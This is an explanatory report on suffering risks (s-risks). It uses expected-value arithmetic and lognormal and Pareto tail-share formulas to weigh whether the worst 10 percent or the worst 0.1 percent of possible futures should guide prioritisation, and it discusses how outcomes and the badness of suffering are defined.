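# Whether the worst 10 percent or the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes should guide efforts to reduce s-risks

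## S-risks and the disagreement over how far into the tail to look

S-risks (suffering risks) are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea comes from a small group of researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of them hold suffering-focused ethical views, which prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks.

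Few people work on reducing s-risks, so their choice of what to work on matters a lot. Some possible futures contain a great deal of suffering and are fairly likely, while others are much worse and much less likely. The disagreement is over how far to look into the tail, the extreme end of this distribution, and whether to focus on the worst tenth of possible outcomes or only the worst thousandth. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the research organisation Center for Reducing Suffering, explains how the answer affects strategy. If the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering, meaning suffering weighted by its probability, it makes sense to study specific scenarios and how to prevent them. If future suffering comes from a wide range of plausible futures, strategies that do some good in many or all of them look better.

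### What counts as an s-risk

Writers define "s-risk" in two ways. The more common definition sets an absolute threshold. The Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), an introductory talk, describes an outcome in which severe suffering occurs on a cosmic scale and far exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. Knutsson's journal article *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. Farmers and slaughterhouses kill some 70 billion land animals a year for meat, but factory farming does not meet this threshold because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude. A brutal world dictatorship might fall short for the same reason. Most s-risk scenarios therefore involve some way of multiplying the number of beings who can suffer, such as settling space or creating artificial minds with feelings.

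The other definition is relative. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and measures significance against the suffering that we should expect in the future anyway. The comparison includes only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. The threshold therefore depends on how much suffering one expects. Someone who already expects the future to hold a million times Earth's past suffering would not call an event significant for adding a thousand times Earth's past suffering, although that event would easily pass the absolute test. The two definitions often cover the same scenarios, and the 2017 talk uses both. The term also has a looser meaning, since people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes worse than human extinction, according to 80,000 Hours.

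Rozas criticises the absolute bar in *Review of the book*, a 2023 discussion of Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*. Rozas finds it hard to say at what point a bad future becomes an s-risk, and would lower the bar to "substantial amounts of suffering". That would include more likely and less severe futures, which is a step towards the 10 percent threshold. But moving the bar cannot settle how far into the tail to look, because these definitions all set a minimum severity but no maximum, so two futures can both be s-risks even if one contains a million times the suffering of the other. Baumann, answering readers' questions online, agreed that s-risks differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and said that the definition tends to obscure this.

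Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by how the suffering comes about:

- In an *incidental* s-risk, suffering is a side effect of some other goal. A civilisation might run huge numbers of detailed simulations for research, for example, with simulated minds that can suffer.
- In an *agential* s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose, as a sadistic ruler with advanced technology might.
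- In a *natural* s-risk, no agent is responsible. If animals on many planets endured hunger, disease and predation as wild animals on Earth do, that would be one.

S-risks are categorized by their cause, so if humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, the resulting suffering would count as incidental. Baumann is less worried about natural s-risks than about the other kinds because nobody has yet observed life beyond Earth. He also cautions that his examples may cover only a small fraction of s-risks. The rest would be scenarios no one has thought of, much as no medieval scholar could have thought of the atomic bomb.

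Under these definitions, the "worst" outcomes in this debate are those that contain the most suffering, not those that are worst all things considered. Knutsson notes that a future generally counts as an s-risk in the literature if it contains vast severe suffering, no matter how many fortunate lives it also contains. A universe that was three quarters happy and one quarter wretched could therefore fall at the far end of the tail.

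### Expected value and the worst tenth of ten futures

Researchers use expected value to compare a likely bad future with an unlikely terrible one. They multiply the amount of suffering in each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results.

In a hypothetical example, ten possible futures each have a probability of 10 percent, and they contain 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 units of suffering. The expected suffering is the average, 10 units, and eight of the ten futures contain less than that. Expected suffering can be high even when the typical future is fairly mild, because a few bad possibilities pull the average up.

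If outcomes are ranked from the most suffering to the least, the worst q of outcomes, where q is a probability such as 10 percent, are those at the top of the list whose probabilities add up to q. Here the worst 10 percent is a single future with 60 units of suffering. It contributes 6 of the 10 expected units, so the tail share, the fraction of all expected suffering that comes from the worst q of outcomes, is 60 percent.

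The worst 0.1 percent needs a finer grain. Suppose the tenth future is really a family of a hundred variants, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and 60 units is their average. They might all be about equally bad. Or 99 of them might contain 30 units each and the last one 3,030, which gives the same average. The ten-future picture looks identical in both cases, but the expected suffering falls in very different places:

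| Part of the distribution | Probability | Share of expected suffering if the variants are alike | Share if one variant is far worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine milder futures | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| The worst tenth, without the worst thousandth | 9.9% | 59.4% | 29.7% |
| The worst thousandth | 0.1% | 0.6% | 30.3% |

Even if we know that the worst tenth of outcomes holds most of the expected suffering, we therefore know very little about how much the worst thousandth holds. Looking only at the most extreme variant would miss almost all of the suffering in the worst tenth if the variants were equally bad. If one were far worse than the others, it would account for half of that suffering, with a hundredth of the worst tenth's probability.

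The table also shows where the disagreement lies. The worst 10 percent of outcomes includes the worst 0.1 percent, so both sides care about the most extreme catastrophes. They can disagree about the remaining 9.9 percent of probability, which is made up of futures that are very bad but not among the very worst. Those futures either deserve attention in their own right or contain so little suffering by comparison that people with scarce resources can neglect them.

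Both percentages are the combined probability of a group of outcomes, and any single scenario among them may be far less likely. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, an essay against dismissing s-risks as too improbable, stresses that catastrophic suffering could come about in many independent ways. Though each may be highly unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs is considerably higher. The worst 0.1 percent could include hundreds of different scenarios.

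### What "focus on the worst outcomes" can mean

People who recommend focusing on the worst outcomes may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The idea that the worst outcomes matter most can be a descriptive claim that most expected suffering lies in a small set of very bad outcomes, which Baumann calls the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis. This claim is about probabilities and amounts of suffering, and someone could accept it without any interest in reducing that suffering.

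More often the phrase is a rule of thumb for directing effort. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* explains that, in theory, one should estimate how much suffering each possible project would prevent in every scenario and weight the results by probability. This is often infeasible, so people use a simpler rule, such as working on the worst cases. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, describes three futures: one free of severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. Someone with a worst-case focus would give priority to preventing the third, even after allowing for its lower probability, because the step from the second to the third is so much larger than the step from the first to the second. Someone who rejects the focus entirely would work towards the first. Baumann also mentions a middle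 course of reducing suffering in futures that are moderately but not extremely bad, which comes close to describing the disputed band.

DiGiovanni limits the rule to avoiding the worst *plausible* outcomes, so how far into the tail to look depends largely on what counts as plausible. Few people would dismiss a one-in-ten catastrophe as implausible, but a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe is closer to the borderline.

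Finally, the phrase can express a criterion of choice on which only improvements in the tail count. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* traces ethical views that give the worst case extra or exclusive attention, including John Rawls's Difference Principle, which judges social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. Such views can rest on pessimism where nobody can assign sharp probabilities, or on the conviction that worse scenarios deserve more attention even where the probabilities are known. The s-risk literature mostly doesn't rely on such views. Baumann and DiGiovanni both aim to reduce *expected* suffering, which gives a unit of suffering the same weight in a terrible future as in an equally likely mild one. The Foundational Research Institute talk also sets the value-based reading aside, and warns against arguing that s-risks must come first simply because they are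 the worst risks. That argument leaves out how probable they are, how preventable they are and how many people are already working to prevent them.

In the example of the ten futures, the description can be true while the rule of thumb favours the less effective project. One project would cut the suffering in the worst future from 60 units to 50, and another would cut it in the second-worst from 20 to 5. The worst future accounts for 60 percent of expected suffering, so the rule of thumb would favour the first project, but the second lowers expected suffering by 1.5 units and the first by only 1. A person who used the worst tenth as a criterion of choice would give the second project no credit. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* argues more generally that even if future suffering is heavily concentrated in the tail, work across a broad range of sources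 may still prevent more of it.

### Two ends of a range

The thresholds of 10 percent and 0.1 percent are best read as the ends of a range with many defensible positions between them, rather than as two schools of thought. Baumann considers cut-offs of 1, 5 and 10 percent and says that they are arbitrary. In his answers to readers, he described the choice as one between worst-case outcomes, median futures and "90th-percentile-badness-futures", meaning futures worse than nine in ten of the alternatives, which puts them at the boundary of the worst 10 percent.

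Where s-risks fall within that range depends on how likely they are. Rozas reports that Baumann's book puts the probability of an s-risk at 0.1 percent or higher. If it were exactly 0.1 percent, the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes would contain every s-risk, and the rest of the worst 10 percent would be futures that are bad but not on an astronomical scale. If it were 10 percent, the worst 10 percent of outcomes would all be s-risks. Baumann's figure is a lower bound, so it is compatible with both cases. 80,000 Hours, which uses the term for outcomes worse than extinction, guesses that they are very unlikely.

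Nobody has settled whether most future suffering will come from the most extreme outcomes or from a broader distribution. The Center for Reducing Suffering's list of research questions includes how tail-heavy the distribution of future suffering is and whether worst-case outcomes account for most of it. In late 2025, Baumann still listed the question as open in the Center's *Facing Up to the Worst*, an invitation to a six-week introductory programme on s-risks.

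## How to measure the share of suffering in the worst outcomes

With ten possible futures, simple arithmetic gives the tail share. The real future could go in far more than ten ways, and nobody can list them all with their probabilities, so calculating a tail share requires an assumption about the general shape of the distribution. That assumption affects the result for the worst 0.1 percent much more than the result for the worst 10 percent.

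### The definition

*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* defines the tail share formally. If E(q) is the expected suffering that comes from the worst q of outcomes, E(1) is the total, and the tail share is

T(q) = E(q) / E(1)

The same quantity can be written in a way that is easier to picture:

T(q) = q × (average suffering in the worst q) / (average suffering over all outcomes)

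For the ten futures, this is 0.1 × 60 / 10, or 60 percent. To account for half of all expected suffering, the worst 10 percent of outcomes must average 5 times as much suffering as outcomes overall, and the worst 0.1 percent must average 500 times as much.

Statisticians already know both parts of the formula. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) calls the ratio the "quantile contribution" and mentions its use for income, risk, energy and emissions. The average of the worst q of outcomes is a standard measure in finance, called conditional value at risk. In *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) derive formulas for this average for many common families of distributions.

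Baumann turns the ratio into a yes-or-no test of the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis by picking a cut-off. His two examples are that more than 50 percent of expected suffering comes from the worst 1 percent of outcomes, or that more than 80 percent comes from the worst 5 percent. Neither test measures the share from the worst 0.1 percent alone.

Measuring the share directly from a record of past harms avoids assumptions about the distribution, but it gives estimates that are too low on average when the tail is heavy, as Taleb and Douady (2014) show in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. An enormous new value adds to the overall total as well as to the top group's sum, so the measured share rises by less and less as the value grows. In one of their simulations, the true share of the top 1 percent was 65.8 percent, but the average estimate was 40.5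 percent from samples of a thousand observations and 60.7 percent from samples of 100 million. Taleb and Douady recommend estimating the shape of the distribution first and calculating the share from that.

### Tail shares for two families of distributions

Baumann suggests modelling the amount of future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful actors cooperate and which values they hold. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) treats the value of the future in a similar way. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution. Its spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the amount of suffering. If six factors are each equally likely to triple the suffering or cut it to a third, σ is √6 × ln 3, or about 2.7. Baumann's question is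 then how large σ is.

To find the tail share of a lognormal, write the amount of suffering as e^(μ + σZ), where Z follows the standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let z be the value that Z exceeds with probability q. It is 1.28 for the worst 10 percent, 2.33 for the worst 1 percent and 3.09 for the worst 0.1 percent. The worst q of outcomes are those in which Z is above z. To get their expected suffering, multiply the height of the bell curve at each point x, which is proportional to e^(−x²/2), by the suffering there, e^(μ + σx), and add up everything above z. The exponents combine neatly:

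σx − x²/2 = σ²/2 − (x − σ)²/2

The result is another bell curve of the same width, with its centre at σ instead of 0, multiplied by the constant e^(μ + σ²/2). That constant is the average suffering over all outcomes, so it cancels when we divide by the total. Only the area of the shifted curve above z remains:

T(q) = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula agrees with the one that Norton and colleagues give for the average of the worst outcomes. It doesn't include the median, so the tail shares would stay the same if every possible future contained a thousand times as much suffering. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) likewise notes that inequality among lognormal incomes depends only on σ.

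A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail. The chance of exceeding an amount x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible amount and a is the tail index. Setting this chance equal to q gives the cut-off for the worst q of outcomes, h = m × q^(−1/a). The outcomes above the cut-off again form a Pareto distribution, with the same tail index but with h as the minimum. When a is above 1, the average of a Pareto distribution is a/(a − 1) times its minimum. The worst q of outcomes are therefore h/m times as bad as the overall average, and multiplying by q gives the tail share:

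T(q) = q × q^(−1/a) = q^(1 − 1/a)

Taleb and Douady derive the same formula. It works only when a is above 1, because otherwise the average is infinite and the ratio has no definite value. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the top 1 percent of a very large sample from such a distribution would hold essentially everything, and so would any other top fraction. (That article labels power laws by a different exponent, equal to a + 1, so its boundary is at 2.)

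The table applies the two formulas. Its percentages, and all other figures in this section without a named source, are this report's own calculations.

| Distribution | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 1% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 76% | 37% | 14% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 96% | 75% | 46% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
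| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |

Under a lognormal distribution, the worst 10 percent of outcomes hold more than half of expected suffering when σ is above 1.28, and the worst 0.1 percent do when σ is above 3.09. A future one standard deviation worse than the median contains 3.6 times as much suffering as the median at σ = 1.28, and 22 times as much at σ = 3.09. Under a Pareto distribution, the worst 10 percent hold more than half when a is below 1.43, and the worst 0.1 percent do when a is below 1.11.

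Across a wide range between these limits, the worst tenth holds most of the suffering and the worst thousandth does not. The disputed band, which is the worst tenth excluding the worst thousandth, has 9.9 percent of the probability. With σ = 2, it holds 63 percent of expected suffering, so looking only at the worst thousandth would miss most of it. With a = 1.1, the band holds 28 percent, about half as much as the worst thousandth.

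The two families also differ in how quickly the share of suffering falls as the threshold narrows. In a Pareto distribution, the worst tenth of any tail always accounts for the same fraction of that tail's suffering. When a is 1.1, that fraction is 81 percent, so the share falls by only about a fifth from the worst 10 percent to the worst 1 percent, and by about a fifth again from there to the worst 0.1 percent. In a lognormal distribution, each step reduces the share by a larger fraction than the one before. With σ = 2, the worst 1 percent account for about half as much suffering as the worst 10 percent, and the worst 0.1 percent for little more than a third as much as the worst 1 percent. Two distributions can therefore have similar shares in the worst 10 percent but very different shares in the worst 0.1 percent.

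### Why a single inequality number cannot settle the threshold

Baumann suggests a third test, borrowed from research on income inequality. It uses the Gini coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how unevenly a total is distributed. The hypothesis counts as true if the coefficient is close to 1, say at least 0.75. For comparison, he cites estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

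The Gini coefficient is twice the area under the curve of tail shares T(q), from q = 0 to q = 1, minus 1. If all outcomes were equally bad, the worst fraction q of outcomes would account for a fraction q of the suffering, so the area would be one half and the coefficient 0. If a vanishingly small group of outcomes accounted for all the suffering, the area and the coefficient would both be 1. The coefficient is 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1 for a lognormal distribution and 1/(2a − 1) for a Pareto distribution.

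A lognormal distribution passes Baumann's Gini test when σ is at least 1.63, but Baumann's other two tests require a much higher σ. The worst 1 percent of outcomes hold more than half of the suffering only when σ is above 2.33, and the worst 5 percent hold more than 80 percent only when σ is above 2.49. Baumann names lognormals with σ of 2 or more among the most plausible distributions that would support the hypothesis. With σ = 2, the Gini coefficient is 0.84, but the distribution fails the other two tests because the worst 1 percent hold only 37 percent of the suffering and the worst 5 percent hold 64 percent. Passing all three tests doesn't show that the worst 0.1 percent hold most of the suffering. In a lognormal with σ = 2.5, which passes them all, the worst 0.1 percent hold only 28 percent.

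The problem is worse when the two distributions come from different families. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.093 has the same Gini coefficient as a lognormal with σ = 2:

| Distribution | Gini coefficient | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 76% | 14% |
| Pareto, a ≈ 1.093 | 0.84 | 82% | 55% |

The worst 10 percent of outcomes account for roughly the same share of suffering under both distributions, but the worst 0.1 percent account for four times as much under the Pareto distribution. Someone who knew only the Gini coefficient couldn't tell whether the most extreme futures accounted for a minor part of the suffering or more than half of it.

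This happens because the Gini coefficient reflects the whole curve. The part below q = 0.1 percent covers only a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it contributes at most 0.002 to the coefficient. Schwarzkopf and Farmer (2008), in *What drives mutual fund asset concentration?*, compared lognormal and Pareto distributions of fund sizes and concluded that the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the tail because it also depends on the body of the distribution. Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index! A New Inequality Measure*, notes that an exponential distribution, which has a fairly thin tail, and a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5 both have a Gini coefficient of exactly 0.5. The worst 0.1 percent of outcomes account for 0.8 percent of the total in the first distribution and 10 percent in the second.

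Real data show the same pattern. In *Higher-order Gini indices*, Han, Wang and Wu (2025) compared household wealth in several countries and found that China, Canada and the United Kingdom have had similar Gini coefficients since 2010. But the richest 1 percent and the richest 10 percent each held a larger share of wealth in China than in the other two.

Replacing the Gini coefficient with another single number doesn't remove the difficulty. Inoua proposes dividing the variance by the average of the squared values, which gives extreme values more weight. In large samples, however, this index approaches 1 for every Pareto distribution with a between 1 and 2, so it would give nearly the same score to a = 1.9, where the worst 0.1 percent hold 4 percent of the total, and to a = 1.1, where they hold 53 percent. Han and colleagues extend the Gini coefficient by measuring the average gap between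 the largest and smallest of n random draws, instead of two. A larger n makes the index more sensitive to the tail, but ten draws will rarely include an outcome from the worst 0.1 percent. Capturing those outcomes would take about a thousand draws, so choosing n would amount to choosing the threshold. Reporting the tail share at each threshold of interest is simpler.

### What a range of six orders of magnitude would imply

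Nobody has measured σ for future suffering. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann comes closest to estimating it when he doubts that the expected suffering in different possible states of the world clearly varies by more than about six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). He doesn't convert this range into a value of σ, which would depend on how much of the distribution the range is meant to cover.

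The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8. If the range runs from three standard deviations below the median to three above, it covers 99.7 percent of outcomes, and σ is 13.8 / 6, or 2.30. The worst 0.1 percent then account for 21.5 percent of expected suffering. If the range runs from two standard deviations below to two above, it covers about 95 percent of outcomes, and σ is 13.8 / 4, or 3.45. The worst 0.1 percent then account for 64 percent. Someone who says "six orders of magnitude" offhand could easily mean either range, but the worst 0.1 percent account for most of the expected suffering only under the second.

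Both calculations also assume that some futures lie outside the range. In a lognormal, the worst 0.1 percent begin 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so even on the wider reading all of them are worse than the top of the supposed range. If six orders of magnitude is instead a hard limit, we should remove the outcomes beyond either end and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This changes the results a lot:

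| How to read "six orders of magnitude" | σ before any cut | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations either way, no limit | 2.30 | 85% | 22% |
| Two standard deviations either way, no limit | 3.45 | 99% | 64% |
| Three standard deviations either way, hard limit | 2.30 | 80% | 8% |
| Two standard deviations either way, hard limit | 3.45 | 84% | 3% |

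On every reading, the worst tenth of outcomes holds at least 80 percent of expected suffering, while the share in the worst thousandth ranges from 3 to 64 percent. With a hard limit, the larger σ gives the worst thousandth a smaller share because it puts more futures near the top of the range, which makes the very worst ones less exceptional.

A limit of this kind arises if only a few factors matter. With the six factors that each triple the suffering or cut it to a third, the worst possible future is 729 times as bad as the median, and the whole range is a little under six orders of magnitude. The worst future has a probability of 1 in 64, so the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes are all equally bad. The average future is 21.4 times as bad as the median, so the worst 0.1 percent contain 0.001 × 729 / 21.4, or 3.4 percent, of expected suffering. A lognormal with the same σ would give 34 percent,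 which is ten times too much. The error is small for the worst 10 percent, where the lognormal gives 92 percent and the true share is 85 percent. A product of a few factors can resemble a lognormal over most of its range but differ greatly at the extreme.

Uncertainty about the distribution's shape can also raise the share of suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. Taleb and Douady prove that if someone is unsure which of several Pareto distributions with the same average is correct, the tail share is at least as large as the average of the shares under each. Suppose the tail index is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.9. The midpoint, 1.5, would put 10 percent of the suffering in the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes. Averaging the shares for 1.1 and 1.9, which are 53 and 4 percent, gives about 29 percent, and the correct share is at least that high. For the worst 10 percent, the same correction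 only raises the share from 46 percent to at least 57 percent. Using a single best guess for the tail index can therefore badly understate the share in the far tail, even when the guess is right on average.

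## What counts as an outcome and how its suffering is weighed

Two people can hold identical beliefs about the future and still calculate different tail shares, because they rank different things or count suffering differently. (Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations. Those for lognormal distributions use the formula T(q) = Φ(σ − z).)

### Final totals and world states

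An outcome could mean a complete future history, ranked by all the suffering it turns out to contain. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann points out that these totals depend partly on questions we may never answer, such as how large the universe is and whether we live in a simulation. That uncertainty alone could make the distribution of suffering across outcomes very unequal.

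He prefers to rank possible states of the world at a particular time, for example once civilisation has reached a steady state. A world state includes which values are powerful, how far the main actors cooperate and what their technology can do. He scores each state by the suffering we would now expect to follow from it, averaged over the questions we can't answer.

Suppose the final total is the product of two independent lognormal factors. One depends on the world state and has σ = 2, and the other depends on the unresolved questions and has σ = 2.5. The variances of the logarithms add, so σ for final totals is √(2² + 2.5²), or 3.20. The score of a world state uses the average of the second factor, which multiplies every score by the same constant, so σ for these scores is still 2.

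| Ranking | σ | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final totals | 3.20 | 97% | 54% |
| World states | 2 | 76% | 14% |

A person who counts final totals as outcomes could correctly say that the worst 0.1 percent hold most expected suffering, while another with the same beliefs who counts world states could correctly deny it. Expected suffering is never more concentrated in the worst world states than in the worst final totals, because scoring a world state averages over unresolved questions, which pulls the scores together. Baumann also considers extreme outcomes more likely to dominate final totals than world states.

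His preference makes sense for choosing between projects. Nobody can change the size of the universe, and a project that prevents 1 percent of the suffering in a small universe may well prevent 1 percent in a large one. A larger universe would then multiply the suffering each project prevents by the same factor. Rozas reports that Baumann's book similarly sets aside suffering that nobody can influence, such as that in unreachable parts of the universe.

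Final totals can also mislead people about which world states to work on. In the example, futures at the edge of the worst 0.1 percent by final total have world states that average 1.93 standard deviations worse than the median. About 2.7 percent of world states are worse than that. Most of the extreme totals therefore come from fairly bad world states in a universe that happens to multiply the damage.

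The argument fails when the unresolved questions affect some projects more than others. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the universe is a thousand times larger than we think. One project would prevent 5 percent of the suffering, but only in the smaller universe, and another would prevent 1 percent, but only in the larger one. The second project prevents about twice as much suffering in expectation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact* mentions a similar case, in which our choices have vastly more impact if we live in a multiverse with many copies of us than if we live in a single universe. Unresolved questions may also matter to people who don't simply maximise expected value, since Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) makes background uncertainty central to an alternative rule of choice.

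The same Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a reason to expect the scores of different world states to be fairly close together. It compares a project that seems likely to spare a billion beings with one that seems likely to spare a thousand. If the second project has a 10 percent chance of also sparing a billion, the expected difference shrinks from a factor of a million to about ten. Similarly, a world state that looks mild may have a high score if it has some chance of going as badly as the worst. But the chance has to be substantial. A one-in-a-million chance would only double the second project's expected impact, leaving a difference of a factor of about 500,000.

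The choice of date matters too. Baumann mentions the arrival of transformative AI, or the state of the world in 100 or 200 years, as alternatives to a steady state. An early date captures most of the variation only if events before then have lasting effects. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* raises the possibility that the coming century will lock in values, institutions and the distribution of power. If the next 100 years settled only half of the variance in the logarithm of suffering, σ would fall from 2 to 1.41. The worst 10 percent of outcomes would then account for 55 percent of expected suffering rather than 76 percent, and the worst 0.1 percent for 5 percent rather than 14 percent.

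### Scenarios and sources of suffering

A scenario is a way the whole future could go, while a source of suffering is something within that future, such as a type of farming or a war. Baumann's tail share is about scenarios. He thinks concentration among scenarios and concentration among sources are probably closely related, because from the point of view of people in the past, today's sources can be seen as scenarios that came true.

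In principle, either kind of concentration can exist without the other. Suppose the worst 0.1 percent of scenarios account for half of all expected suffering, but a hundred sources contribute equally to the suffering in those scenarios. Each source's contribution there is then only 0.5 percent of all expected suffering. Now suppose every scenario contains the same amount of suffering, and 90 percent of it always comes from the same source. The worst 0.1 percent of scenarios then account for only 0.1 percent of expected suffering, but that source is an obvious target for anyone who wants to reduce suffering.

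The Center for Reducing Suffering's essay on fat-tailed distributions applies its argument to both sources and scenarios. It uses word frequencies in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, to show that a small percentage can include many items. In the corpus, 135 words, or 0.27 percent of the vocabulary, account for half of all word occurrences. A programme to prevent 135 different sources of suffering would not be narrow.

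The "worst 1 percent of sources" also depends on how people divide sources. Fish farming could count as one source or as a separate source for each species. Scenarios don't have this problem, because their worst 1 percent is measured by probability. Dividing a scenario into ten equally bad versions, each a tenth as likely, leaves the tail share unchanged.

### Futures with almost no suffering

Baumann considers the argument that most futures contain almost no suffering relative to the physical maximum, though he gives no figure for how many. By that standard, even a future with as much suffering as the present might count as having almost none.

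If half of all futures are nearly empty, the worst 10 percent overall are the worst 20 percent of the rest. More generally, if a fraction p is empty, the worst q of all futures are the worst q/(1 − p) of the others. The table shows the effect when the remaining futures follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 2:

| Futures with almost no suffering | Held by the worst 10% overall | Held by the worst 0.1% overall |
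|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 14% |
| 50% | 88% | 19% |
| 90% | 100% | 37% |
| 99% | 100% | 76% |

The share of futures that are empty must therefore be much closer to 100 percent to support a focus on the worst 0.1 percent than to support a focus on the worst 10 percent. If 90 percent of futures are empty, the worst 10 percent contain all the suffering, but most of it is still outside the worst 0.1 percent. The worst 0.1 percent contain most of the suffering only when nearly all futures are empty.

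Some disagreements about thresholds may arise because some people leave out futures in which civilisation never spreads through space. If civilisation has a one-in-ten chance of spreading, and suffering is negligible otherwise, then someone who recommends focusing on the worst 1 percent of futures in which it spreads is recommending a focus on the worst 0.1 percent of all futures.

### Suffering that a civilisation prevents

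The measures so far count how much suffering a future contains. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed*, Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding look instead at the difference human civilisation makes. The distribution of humanity's impact has two tails because humanity might cause an enormous amount of suffering, but might also prevent an enormous amount, mainly by settling regions of space that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise take.

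Baumann and Vinding think that humanity will probably cause more suffering than it prevents. Tomasik (2011, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*) also thinks space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it. How uneven the tails are depends largely on whether other civilisations will ever reach the places humanity could reach. Baumann and Vinding quote Lukas Finnveden's estimate, based on the assumption that our existence is evidence for a universe with many observers. On that assumption, other civilisations would occupy about 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time we arrived, and would eventually reach about 70 percent of the rest if we did not.

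If humanity settled that remainder, 70 percent of its territory would otherwise have gone to someone else. Ignoring differences in arrival times, humanity would reduce total suffering if it caused less than 70 percent as much per region as the others would have. Nobody knows how much suffering humanity would cause compared with the others. Baumann and Vinding suggest treating humanity as a random draw from N civilisations that together cause total suffering S, which gives an expected suffering of S/N, but they stress that little can be inferred from this average about the distribution's shape. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* describes the comparison between civilisations as almost unresearched.

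The tail share is no longer a meaningful percentage when impacts can be positive or negative. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of causing 100 units of suffering, a 10 percent chance of preventing 90, and otherwise makes no difference. The expected net effect is 1 unit of suffering, but the worst tenth of outcomes contributes 10, so the formula gives a share of 1,000 percent. It is more sensible to add up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction, which puts 53 percent of the total expected effect in the worst tenth and 47 percent in the best.

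Baumann and Vinding suggest that it might be best to focus on roughly the 15 percent of outcomes at each end. This covers far more of the distribution than the worst 10 percent alone and changes which projects look good. Preventing human extinction could help stop suffering caused by aliens but make suffering caused by humans more likely, whereas better values and more cooperation would help at both ends.

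### When twice the suffering is more than twice as bad

People can rank outcomes in the same order and still disagree about how much worse one is than another. In the calculations above, twice as much suffering is twice as bad. Badness could instead grow as the amount of suffering to the power k, so that with k = 2, twice the suffering is four times as bad. The choice of k is a judgement about how bad the outcomes are and is separate from any attitude to risk.

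The logarithm of S^k is k times the logarithm of S, so if S is lognormal, σ becomes kσ. S^k exceeds x when S exceeds x^(1/k). If S follows a Pareto distribution, the probability of this is (m^k/x)^(a/k), so the tail index becomes a/k.

With σ = 2, the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes account for 14 percent of expected badness when k is 1 and more than half once k exceeds 1.55. With a Pareto tail index of 1.5, raising k from 1 to 1.25 increases their share from 10 to 32 percent. At k = 1.5, expected badness becomes infinite and the share is undefined. Two people with the same forecasts can therefore defend different thresholds if they choose different values of k, and more evidence about the future may not resolve their disagreement.

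Whether a k above 1 is reasonable depends on whether futures differ in the number of victims or in the intensity of their suffering. Few people would say that a victim's suffering is worse because there are already many other victims. The view that badness rises faster than intensity is more plausible. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) describes a version of this view in which badness rises so steeply that one instance of the most extreme suffering outweighs any amount of mild suffering that could physically exist.

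To separate the two effects, suppose that everyone in a given future suffers equally, and that total suffering is the number of beings multiplied by the intensity for each. If number and intensity vary independently and each has σ = 1.41, the total has σ = 2:

| How to score a future | Held by the worst 10% | Held by the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total suffering | 76% | 14% |
| Total suffering, squared | over 99% | 82% |
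| Number of beings × intensity squared | 97% | 53% |
| Average suffering per being | 55% | 5% |

Weighting intensity matters much less if futures differ mainly in the number of beings. If intensity has σ = 0.5 and the total has σ = 2, squaring intensity raises the worst 0.1 percent's share of suffering from 14 to 18 percent. Suffering in s-risk scenarios is usually astronomical because of the number of beings, so concern about extreme intensity may support the 0.1 percent threshold less than it first appears.

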